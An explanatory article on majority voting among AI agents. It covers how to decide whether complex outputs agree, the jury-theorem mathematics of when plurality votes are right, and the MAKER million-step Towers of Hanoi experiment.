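# Voting among AI agents on complex outputs: how to decide whether two answers agree

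## What does it mean for agents' outputs to agree?

Voting among AI agents gets one answer from several attempts at the same task. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works on a task with little supervision. The user gives the task to several agents, or runs one agent several times, and keeps the most common answer. The winning answer needs more votes than any other (a plurality), but not necessarily more than half (an absolute majority). Counting the votes requires deciding which answers are the same, which takes some work when the answers are longer than a number.

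Suppose a small charity has received six donations, of £10, £15, £20, £30, £50 and £200, and asks five agents for the median. The median of an even number of values is usually the average of the middle two, so the right answer is £25. The agents reply "25", "25.0", "£25", "54.17" and "54.17". The last two have calculated the mean by mistake. A script that compares the replies character by character counts one vote for each of the correct replies and two for 54.17, so the wrong answer wins. A script that strips the currency sign and compares the same replies as numbers counts three votes for 25 and two for 54.17, so the right answer wins.

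Now the charity asks for a short program that computes the median of any list. No two agents write the same text, so comparing the text gives five groups of one. If we compare the programs' results instead, the groups depend on which lists we try. On a list of three donations, all five programs return the same value. On the list of six, three programs average the two middle values and two return the lower one. On an empty list, one of the averaging programs returns zero and the other four programs stop with an error. The vote is five to nothing using only the first list, three to two using the first two, and two-two-one using all three.

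Finally, the charity asks for a paragraph of advice on what amount its donation form should suggest. One agent recommends £25, and another recommends £25 with buttons for £10 and £50 beside it. A third recommends £20, so as not to put off small donors, a fourth recommends "roughly what a typical supporter gives", and a fifth recommends suggesting no amount at all. These votes can't be counted until someone says what the charity will do with the answer. If it only wants to know whether to suggest an amount, the result is four to one. If it needs a figure, £25 has two votes, or three if "a typical supporter" means the median one. If the buttons matter, no two agents agree.

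### Sampling and voting

Voting suits language models because the same model can answer a question differently each time it runs. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its answers can vary if it draws each token at random from its probability distribution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this into a method called self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The usual practice at the time was to have the model write out its reasoning before the answer and to take the most probable token at every step. They instead sampled 40 separate lines of reasoning, compared only the final answers, and kept the most frequent one. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The scores are now out of date, but the procedure is still in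 use. It relies on the hypothesis that different sound lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers.

If the samples give final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, self-consistency returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 when the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. For complex outputs, most of the difficulty is in that equals sign. On arithmetic problems Wang and colleagues could settle it with a parser that took the first number after the words "The answer is". They were open about the limit. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers, and they thought it could extend to open-ended text only with "a good metric of consistency" between outputs.

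Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, give an example where voting by exact comparison fails. The answer is a list of names, and no two sampled lists are identical, so every list gets one vote. They instead showed all the responses to a language model and asked it to pick the most consistent one.

### Agreement and correctness

An agreement test, which decides whether two outputs count as the same answer, is easy to confuse with a correctness check, which decides whether a single output is right. Proof checkers and full test suites for programs are correctness checks.

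Anyone with a cheap and reliable correctness check has no need of a vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, set out the arithmetic. If each of $N$ independent agents is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is right is $1-(1-p)^N$. With five agents that are each right 30% of the time, that comes to 83%, and an ideal checker will find the correct candidate wherever there is one. A vote needs more than that, because the correct answer must also be the most common. In their experiments with 13 small and medium-sized open models, at least one of 30 agents had the right answer on 54.4% of GSM8K problems, against 34.3% for a single agent. Voting captured almost none of that 20-point gain. (Their prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably held the scores down.)

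The gap is sometimes smaller. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reports that on *GPQA-Diamond*, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, all five answers in a batch were the same letter in 520 of 594 batches. Even a perfect selector could have added only about three points, because the answers in a batch rarely differed.

In both experiments the answers were numbers or letters, which are easy to compare. So a wrong answer can still win the vote even when the agreement test is nearly flawless. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the extreme case of two automated graders that mark every submission "pass". They agree 100% of the time but do not distinguish good work from bad.

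Voting is still useful when people can compare outputs but can't check whether they are correct. Such checks are often missing. For example, nobody has a test suite for the charity's paragraph of advice. Comparing two outputs can also be easier than judging either of them, and Chen and colleagues found some evidence of this. On maths problems, the response their model chose as most consistent matched the choice of an ordinary vote more often than either method got the problem right.

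### Oracles and pseudo-oracles

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. They call a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Often no oracle is available, and Weyuker drew attention to programs that people write because they do not know the answer. For these, Davis and Weyuker proposed a pseudo-oracle, which is a second program for the same job, written independently by another team or in another programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input and accepts the result if the outputs match. This method uses agreement as a substitute for checking correctness, so a wrong result passes if both programs make the same mistake.

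Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis had introduced a similar method, N-version programming, in 1977. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, all the versions run, and a decision algorithm picks the output, in the simplest case the most frequent one. The method relies on independent teams seldom making identical errors, an assumption that a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson put in doubt. The specification also had to fix the comparison in advance: the format of the values to compare, the points in the run at which to compare them, the comparison algorithm, and the response to each possible result. This requirement matters a good deal for AI agents, because with language models it is tempting to collect the outputs first and look for a way to compare them afterwards.

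Barr and colleagues express the N-version vote as an oracle that counts how often the most frequent output occurs among $k$ versions and accepts if the count is at least a threshold $t$. Setting $t = k$ requires unanimity, as a pseudo-oracle does with two programs. With five versions, $t = 3$ requires an absolute majority. If no output reaches the threshold, the system can abstain, returning no answer.

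Oracles differ in strength. Jarmak defines the strength of a correctness check as the range of plausible wrong behaviour it can reject, and illustrates this with a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues. They expanded the tests for a popular set of programming problems 80-fold and ran the same programs against them. Because the original tests had accepted wrong programs, measured success rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model got, and the ranking of the models changed.

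### False splits and false merges

An agreement test can make two kinds of error, and its strength depends on how rarely it makes each. One is a false split, in which the test puts two outputs that are the same for the task into different groups. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "the FBI", "F.B.I." and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which are one answer but which a plain string comparison counts as three.

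A false merge is the opposite error, where the test groups together two outputs that differ in a way that matters. The matching procedure in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) lets answers match if they differ by a factor of 100, so that 0.25 can match 25 when one agent writes a fraction and another a percentage. This is sensible for percentages, but for the charity's median it would group an agent that answered £0.25 with the agents that answered £25.

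*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) calls a test oracle complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. The paper's example of an incomplete oracle is one that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though 1.3334 is precise enough for the application. By the same definitions, a complete agreement test for pairs of outputs makes no false splits, and a sound one makes no false merges. Neither property is enough on its own, because a test that accepts every pair is complete and a test that rejects every pair is sound.

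False splits take votes away from whichever answer can be written in the most ways, which is how £25 lost to 54.17 even though three of the five agents had it right. False merges add answers to a group that don't belong there. The group can then win when it should have lost. Even when it should have won, the system has to return one of its members and may pick a wrong one.

### Why counting needs an equivalence relation

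Counting votes means sorting outputs into groups that do not overlap, which works only if the agreement test is an equivalence relation. If $x \sim y$ means "$x$ agrees with $y$", the relation must be reflexive ($x \sim x$ for every output), symmetric (if $x \sim y$ then $y \sim x$) and transitive (if $x \sim y$ and $y \sim z$ then $x \sim z$). Every output then belongs to exactly one group, the group sizes add up to the number of agents, and the largest group is well defined unless there is a tie. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) uses an equivalence relation to define its vote across several models, with a different rule for each kind of task. Multiple-choice answers agree if they give the same option letter, and maths answers agree if their final answers are mathematically equal.

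Practical tests break all three properties. Reflexivity fails under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, where the special value NaN ("not a number") does not equal itself. If five programs that compute a median all return NaN for an empty list, a naive comparison would put them in five separate groups.

A voting system that borrows a prompt written for grading may not treat the two answers symmetrically. The prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) has a model judge whether two answers are equivalent, but labels one the attempt and the other the reference. Those labels suit an exam, but neither of two agents' answers is a reference, and swapping them could change the verdict.

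Transitivity causes the most trouble, because any tolerance breaks it. Suppose three agents answer 6.6, 6.7 and 6.8, and the test accepts differences of up to 0.1. Then 6.7 agrees with both 6.6 and 6.8, but 6.6 and 6.8 do not agree with each other. A script that compares each new answer with the first member of each group will put all three together if 6.7 arrives first, but will leave 6.8 on its own if the answers arrive in ascending order. The winner of a close vote can therefore depend on the order of the answers. Rounding every answer to one decimal place before comparing restores transitivity, since each number rounds to exactly one value, but it places some nearly equal answers, such as 6.649 and 6.651, in different groups.

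Judgements by a language model are not guaranteed to be transitive either, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of comparisons. *TACT-Bench* (2026) had two people check 100 verdicts by GPT-4.1 on whether two short descriptions recorded the same facts, half of them "equivalent" and half "not equivalent". On average, the people agreed with the model 91% of the time. Comparing every pair of answers from five agents takes ten verdicts. If each had an independent 9% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong about 61% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors are not independent and some of the disagreements may be human mistakes.

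Another approach is to ask a model to group the answers directly. *D-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, gives a model three answers, asks whether at least two share a meaning, and has it copy one answer word for word from the majority group. This produces a single grouping, though not necessarily the right one.

### The main agreement tests

Exact match counts two outputs as the same answer only if they are identical, character by character or value by value. A canonical form is a standard way of writing an output, such as a single format for all dates. Converting outputs to it first lets exact match work on answers that differ only in presentation. Structural equivalence compares the parts of two outputs and how those parts relate, but allows changes such as renaming or reordering. Behavioural equivalence requires two programs to produce the same results, in practice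 on a finite set of inputs. Semantic equivalence is a yes-or-no judgement of whether two outputs mean the same thing for the purposes of the task. Semantic similarity scores how close two outputs are in meaning, and becomes an agreement test once someone sets a minimum score.

Working systems often combine several tests of agreement. The procedure in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* first removes spacing, brackets and capitalization, then compares numbers within a tolerance. It compares lists and matrices element by element, and rearranges equations into a common form ($x = y$ becomes $x - y = 0$) before testing whether they are algebraically equivalent.

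## When is the most common answer likely to be right?

Even with a perfect agreement test, how often a vote is right depends on how reliable the agents are and whether their wrong answers tend to be the same. The mathematics started with juries, and software engineers later extended it to programs with many possible outputs.

### Two possible answers

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Several voters choose between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, in which every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is more than ½, and the voters are independent, so that knowing whether one is right gives no information about the others. The probability that a majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters $n$ and approaches 1:

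$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that the majority is right 75.3% of the time with 11 such voters and 92.6% with 51. Adding voters helps much less when each is right only 51% of the time, and even with 1,001 of them the majority is right just 73.7% of the time.

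When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35% of the time, and fifteen such voters do so 21% of the time.

### More than two outputs

When there are only two options, all the wrong voters agree with each other. Programs and AI agents usually have more ways to be wrong. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, worked out how this affects N-version programming. Earlier reliability models had treated matching outputs as correct. McAllister and colleagues instead asked how likely an output is to be correct when a given number of versions agree on it.

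For two possible outputs, their formula gives odds of $(p/(1-p))^d$ that the larger group is right when it leads by $d$ votes. If fifteen versions are each right 80% of the time ($p = 0.8$), the larger group in an eight-to-seven split is right 80% of the time, no better than a single version, but in a nine-to-six split it is right 98% of the time. If each version is right 51% of the time, even an answer that all fifteen give is right only 65% of the time, and if each is right 49% of the time, a unanimous answer is probably wrong.

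Their general model has $r$ possible outputs, exactly one of them correct. Each version is right with probability $p$, the versions fail independently, and a version that fails is equally likely to give any of the $r-1$ wrong outputs. The probability of any particular wrong output is therefore

$$q = \frac{1-p}{r-1}$$

Adding versions helps if each one is more likely to give the correct output than any particular wrong one, that is, if $p > q$. Substituting for $q$ and rearranging gives

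$$p > \frac{1-p}{r-1} \iff (r-1)\,p > 1-p \iff p > \frac{1}{r}$$

This threshold is Condorcet's ½ when $r = 2$, one third with three possible outputs, and one quarter with four, so agents that are usually wrong can still be right as a group. The report's tables for three outputs show that adding versions makes the vote more accurate above the threshold and less accurate below it. When each version is right 40% of the time, the vote is right 47% of the time with seven versions and 53% with fifteen. When each is right 30% of the time, the vote's accuracy falls from 27% with seven versions to 24% with fifteen.

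### How many have to agree?

McAllister and colleagues compared the absolute majority with two other rules. Consensus voting, which they proposed, is plurality voting with ties broken at random. 2-of-$n$ voting requires only two matching outputs.

Suppose eleven versions with three possible outputs split five, three and three. A rule requiring an absolute majority of six votes returns nothing, while consensus voting returns the output with five. If they split five, five and one, and one of the larger groups is correct, consensus voting picks it half the time. McAllister and colleagues considered this better than declaring a failure, provided that a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer. Otherwise, the system may do better to abstain.

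One of the report's examples has five versions, four possible outputs and an average reliability of 0.623. An absolute majority is right 73.5% of the time and consensus voting 85.1%. The difference comes from cases where exactly two versions are right. Those two win if the three wrong outputs all differ, and tie if two of the wrong outputs match. An absolute majority requires three matching outputs, so it can't pick the right answer in any of these cases. The best single version is right 81.9% of the time, so using it alone would be better than taking an absolute majority of the five, provided one knew which version it was.

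The report's tables also compare the rules at fixed levels of reliability:

| Rule | Seven versions, each right 50% of the time | Fifteen versions, each right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute majority | 50% | 5% |
| Consensus, three possible outputs | 67% | 24% |
| 2-of-$n$, if wrong outputs never match | 94% | 96% |

The last row looks too good to be true, and for most real systems it is. It assumes an infinite number of possible outputs, so that two versions can match only by both being right. In the model with $r$ outputs, two given versions produce the same wrong output with probability

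$$(r-1)\,q^2 = \frac{(1-p)^2}{r-1}$$

With 100 possible wrong outputs and versions that are right half the time, the chance that two given versions produce the same wrong output is 0.25%. Five versions make ten pairs, so a vote contains 0.025 wrong matches on average. Fifteen versions make 105 pairs and average 0.26 wrong matches, so the rule becomes riskier as the number of versions grows. The rule doesn't work when there is only one possible wrong output. Five versions that are each right half the time will then give both outputs at least two votes five-eighths of the time, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. 2-of-$n$ voting is therefore safe only when wrong answers rarely match.

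### When some wrong answers are more popular than others

The threshold of $1/r$ depends on wrong answers being equally likely, which they seldom are. If 40% of agents give the correct answer, 50% give one wrong answer and 10% another, $p$ is above one third but the correct answer will usually lose.

List and Goodin proved a version of Condorcet's theorem for votes among $k$ options. If voters are independent and each is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one, the probability that the correct option wins a plurality approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This holds even if each voter's chance of being correct is below ½. For samples from a language model, *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that the probability of a correct answer getting more votes than a single wrong one tends to 1 if the correct answer is the likelier of the two, and to 0 if it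 is the less likely. With enough votes, the most probable answer will therefore almost certainly win, even if it is wrong.

How quickly it wins depends on its lead over the runner-up. In List and Goodin's calculations, a correct answer with probability 0.40 against rivals at 0.35 and 0.25 is the sole winner 69% of the time with 101 voters. A correct answer with probability 0.35 against rivals at 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 wins 97% of the time. The voters in the second case are individually less reliable, but their errors are better spread. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general guarantee. With $K$ independent votes, $m$ possible answers and a lead of $\gamma$, the most probable answer wins with probability at least

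$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee, because the lead is squared in the bound. The bound is conservative, and in practice the result often settles after fewer votes.

It is much harder for a correct answer to win an absolute majority than a plurality. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that a plurality vote is at least as likely to be right for any number of voters, since any answer that more than half of them give is also the most common one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers from a small language model to each of 500 competition maths problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it made up more than half of the answers on only 20%, so requiring an absolute majority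 would have solved fewer problems than taking a single answer.

More sampling did not raise the vote's accuracy much above 45%. Accuracy had levelled off by about 64 answers per problem, although the correct answer appeared at least once among the 256 samples on 88% of problems. When the most common answer is wrong, extra samples make it more certain to win the vote.

### The effective output space

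When errors concentrate on a few answers, a large number of possible outputs makes voting look more reliable than it is. McAllister and colleagues simulated five versions that were each right 95% of the time, with ten possible wrong outputs, one of which received 99.91% of the failures. Consensus voting was right 99.884% of the time, the same as voting by absolute majority, so the system behaved as if it had only two possible outputs. They called this a reduction of the output space, in which a very visible error partitions the outputs into a few equivalence classes. For a conservative estimate of reliability, they recommended assuming two possible outputs ($r = 2$).

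An agreement test also shrinks the output space, by design. The simplest measure of the effective output space is the number of distinct answers left after grouping, but this gives a rare answer as much weight as a common one. Bay and Yearick use $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. This equals $r$ if $r$ answers are equally likely and falls towards 1 as one answer dominates. On their maths problems, the median was about thirteen.

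Two independent agents that are each right with probability $p$ will agree on the correct answer with probability $p^2$, however many wrong answers there are. A longer list of wrong answers only makes it harder for the wrong agents to form a group, so a large output space is not in itself bad for voting. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that it is, on the grounds that two voters who choose evenly among many answers hardly ever agree, but such voters are guessing. The paper also reports a less encouraging experiment, in which 20 voters diagnosed 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diseases. Voting beat the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points. The best model is a harder baseline than the average voter, but a user would be choosing between voting and the best model.

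### What grouping errors do to the result

Once an agreement test has sorted the outputs, the agents are in effect voting for groups. With enough independent votes, the group with the highest total probability wins. If the system then returns a random member of the winning group $G$, it is right with probability

$$\frac{P(\text{correct answers in } G)}{P(G)}$$

The examples below show what this means in practice.

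Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, but the correct answer comes in ten wordings, each with probability 0.06. One wrong answer always comes in the same words and has probability 0.20. The other 0.20 is spread over twenty rare wrong answers. Exact match splits the correct votes among the ten wordings, so the common wrong answer is more than three times as likely as any one of them. A vote of three agents is still right about 59% of the time, because most of those votes are ties that the system breaks at random. As the number of agents grows, accuracy falls towards zero. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound for such cases. When a wrong answer has probability $p_w$ and a correct one has a smaller probability $p_c$, the correct one gets at least as many of $N$ votes with probability below $e^{-N(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p_c})^2}$. Adding up this bound for the ten wordings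 shows that 200 agents have less than a 0.3% chance of electing any correct answer.

If the agreement test counts the ten wordings as one answer, the correct answer leads with a probability of 0.60, against 0.20 for the most common wrong answer. Even five agents will then give the correct answer an absolute majority 68% of the time. The number of distinct answers falls only from 31 to 22, but Bay and Yearick's measure drops from 12.8 to 2.5 because most of the variety was in wording.

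*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a question has at most $\ell$ correct answers, a plurality vote can go wrong only when at least $1/(\ell+1)$ of the votes are wrong. This threshold is one half when there is one correct answer, but falls to one eleventh when there are ten correct wordings that the test fails to recognize as the same. So ten correct agents who all phrase the answer differently can lose to two agents who give the same wrong answer. The result also covers answers that really are different but equally good, such as two valid proofs of a theorem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has raised the same difficulty for tasks with many good answers.

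False merges can also make a correct answer lose. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40 and three different wrong answers have 0.20 each. If the agreement test keeps the wrong answers separate, the correct answer wins a vote among many agents. If the test groups them together, they win with a combined probability of 0.60. With five agents, the false merge lowers the chance that the vote is right from 51% to 32%, which is worse than the 40% chance from asking one agent. This could happen if a test compared programs on too few inputs, or if it compared only the first line of each answer and the wrong answers all began the same way.

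A merge can also mix right and wrong answers. If the correct answer has probability 0.40 and the test groups it with a wrong answer that has 0.20, the group has a combined probability of 0.60 and wins the vote. A member drawn at random from the group is right only two times in three, whereas a large vote without the merge would almost always be right. One remedy is to hold a second vote inside the winning group using a stricter test, which here would favour the correct answer by two to one. This fails if the stricter test counts different wordings of the correct answer as separate answers.

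Grouping the correct answer with a wrong one can sometimes make a vote more accurate. Suppose each agent gives the correct answer with probability 0.25, one wrong answer with probability 0.35 and another with probability 0.20, and all other answers are rare. If these answers are kept separate, a large vote is almost always wrong. If the correct answer is merged with the wrong answer at 0.20, the combined group wins with 0.45, and a random member of it is right 56% of the time. Nobody should rely on this luck, but it means that the number of grouping errors is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

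A numerical tolerance can easily group right answers with wrong ones. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister give the example of five versions that return 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3, with a tolerance wide enough to count all five as equal. If any value within 0.1 of 3.5 is acceptable, only 3.4 is right, and a random choice from the five is wrong four times in five.

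Making a non-transitive test transitive can widen a group further. In *Application of majority voting and consensus voting algorithms in N-version software*, Tsarev, Durmuş and colleagues (2018) take the outputs 1.5531, 1.5533, 1.5537, 1.5544 and 1.5546 with a tolerance of 0.0005. The first and third differ by 0.0006, but both agree with the second. Their method groups outputs connected by a chain of agreements, so the first three form a group and win the vote three to two. The method always produces an equivalence relation, but a sixth output at 1.5541 would connect the two groups. All six would then count as the same answer, although the smallest and largest differ by three times the tolerance.

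A vote is only as reliable as the average agent if the agreement test matches none of the outputs or all of them. With no matches, every output is in a group of one and the vote is a tie, and if everything matches, there is only one group. In both cases, the answer has to be picked at random from all the outputs. A vote can be more reliable than the average agent only if the test matches some answers and separates others. It can also be less reliable, as it is when the test merges the three wrong answers.

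### The independence assumption

All the probabilities above assume that agents err independently, apart from sharing the same tendency towards particular answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, voters who never communicate may still not be independent, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. One voter's mistake then makes it more likely that the others have made one too. AI agents' errors can also have common causes, such as an ambiguous prompt or an error in their training data.

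Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the same model and found that its success rate on a given problem varied by little more than sampling noise. This suggests that repeated samples from one model on a fixed question behave much like independent draws. But they all come from the same distribution, so if a wrong answer is the most likely one, it is also the most likely one in every additional sample.

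This is why an average accuracy above the threshold does not guarantee a good vote. Suppose questions have two possible answers, and agents are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. The average agent is right 60% of the time, but a very large vote answers nearly all of the easier half correctly and almost none of the harder half, so it is right only about 50% of the time. The encyclopedia's most realistic jury theorem assumes that voters are independent given everything that influences them all. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which those influences favor the right answer, plus half the cases in which they favor neither. It therefore stays below 100% if some cases mislead most voters.

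Using different models can help, but not if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth about two independent votes.

### Giving reliable agents more weight

So far each agent has had one vote. Where some are known to be better than others, equal votes waste information. In 1995 Leung proposed maximum likelihood voting, which returns the output most likely to be correct given each version's record. It assumes independence, a single correct output and $r-1$ equally likely wrong ones. If version $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the likelihood that an output is correct is proportional to

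$$\prod_{i \in \Phi} \frac{p_i\,(r-1)}{1-p_i}$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of versions that returned it.

Suppose one agent is right 95% of the time and disagrees with two agents that are each right 60% of the time and agree with each other. With two possible outputs, the better agent's factor is 19 and the other two agents' factors multiply to 2.25, so the method picks the better agent's answer. With eleven possible outputs and the same accuracies, the figures are 190 and 225, so the method picks the pair's answer. The result changes because two agents are less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance when there are more possible outputs.

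The factor is above 1 only if $p_i > 1/r$, which is McAllister, Sun and Vouk's threshold again. If an agent is below the threshold, its support counts against an answer. Kim and colleagues show that if all versions are equally reliable and above the threshold, the method gives the same results as consensus voting.

They also tested it on 20 independently written versions of an avionics program, many of which failed on the same inputs. They estimated reliability on one set of 500 inputs and tested the voting on another 500. Maximum likelihood voting usually did about as well as the best version in each group and better than consensus voting, especially when the versions differed a lot in quality. There were exceptions, including one group of three versions that got 468 of the 500 inputs right under maximum likelihood voting and 482 under consensus voting.

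The same method would require a record of each AI agent's accuracy on similar questions with known answers. Even a good record may not help much if the agents tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports results for weighting the judges by accuracy and for an older statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of equally able independent judges.

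## When is exact match enough?

Exact match never treats two different answers as the same, as long as the system compares everything that matters, but it splits the vote when a correct answer can take more than one form. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used exact match to decide more than a million votes in a row without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, worked on a puzzle in which every step has one right answer.

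### One agent for each move

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, language models that wrote out the whole solution could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but not with more. One wrong move ruins the solution, and a model that gets 99% of its moves right will, on average, make its first mistake after about a hundred moves.

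MAKER starts a new agent for every move. Each agent is a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model that the group chose for its low cost. The prompt gives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent replies with the next move and the resulting position, both in a fixed format. For example, [2, 2, 1] moves disk 2 from peg 2 to peg 1. The next agent starts from the position that won the vote and receives none of the earlier reasoning.

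Several agents attempt each move. A short program extracts the move and the new position from each reply as lists of numbers, and two replies agree only if their move lists are identical and their position lists are identical. The comparison ignores the reasoning before the lists, which varies from reply to reply. Reading the values as lists also removes differences in spacing, so the program in effect converts each reply to a canonical form.

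### How large a lead is enough?

MAKER keeps asking new agents until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, so the number of votes varies. Meyerson and colleagues call this rule first-to-ahead-by-$k$.

To work out how reliable this is, they assume the worst case, in which every wrong agent gives the same wrong answer. Each vote is then right with probability $p$ and goes to the single rival with probability $1-p$. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the chance that the vote picks the right answer is

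$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

These are the odds that McAllister, Sun and Vouk found for a group that leads by a given number of votes. A task of $s$ steps succeeds only if every vote does, so its chance of success is this expression raised to the power $s$. Setting that equal to a target $t$ and solving for $k$ gives the smallest lead that will do:

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil$$

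The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a 95% chance of finishing a million steps without an error, the formula gives 3.65 at $p = 0.99$ and 2.43 at $p = 0.999$, so the system needs leads of four and three votes, respectively.

| Chance that one agent is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 96% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 98% |
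| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |

The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. At $p = 0.99$, each extra vote of lead lets the system take about 99 times as many steps at the same reliability, so even a billion steps need a lead of only six. But cutting the lead from four to three lowers the chance of a million correct steps from 99% to 36%.

Stopping as soon as one answer leads by four votes also takes fewer votes than polling a fixed number of agents. If each agent is right 99% of the time, a fixed group needs nine agents per step to make errors about as rare. Stopping at a lead of four takes 4.1 votes on average, because the first four agents usually agree.

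GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in a thousand moves, so Meyerson and colleagues set $k = 3$. The formula also requires independent errors. They checked this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, nearly all the votes ended within the first few rounds, and the system finished the puzzle without an error.

### Why the steps have to be short

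An agent could make several moves before the system compares the results, which would mean fewer votes. Meyerson and colleagues calculated what this would cost. If each agent makes $m$ moves and $c$ is the cost of generating one move, the expected cost of the whole task is approximately

$$\frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{p^{\,m-1}\,(2p-1)}$$

(The formula for $k_{\min}$ then has $m/s$ in place of $1/s$, because there are fewer votes to win.)

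The factor $p^{m-1}$ appears because long outputs rarely match as a whole. An agent gets all $m$ moves right with probability $p^m$. In this model, the most popular wrong reply contains one particular mistake and has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. Together they make up a share $p^{m-1}$ of all replies. The rest match neither, so they don't help the system choose between the two. On average, the system has to generate $p^{-(m-1)}$ replies to get each one that counts as a vote for either.

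At $p = 0.99$, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 moves per agent and 23,000 for 1,000 moves. Having fewer votes lowers the required lead from four to three, so the total cost rises by a factor of about two in the first case and 17,000 in the second. With 1,000 moves, an average reply contains ten mistakes. Two such replies would agree on about 98% of their moves, but exact match would put them in different groups.

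These figures are optimistic for long outputs because they assume that an agent is as accurate on its thousandth move as on its first, and that only one reply is correct. Most long outputs can be written correctly in many ways. A ten-sentence answer with two acceptable wordings for each sentence has 1,024 correct versions, and exact match treats each one as a different answer.

### Discarding suspicious replies

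MAKER throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks another agent. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten in replies longer than about 700 tokens. One agent, for example, listed disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

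The experiment compared two parsers, the programs that extract the answer from a reply, which handled formatting errors differently. One repaired common mistakes, such as a missing bracket. The other rejected the reply unless the move was exactly three whole numbers and the position contained each of the 20 disks exactly once. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. This happened on many more steps with the repairing parser and long replies allowed, and on fewer with the strict parser.

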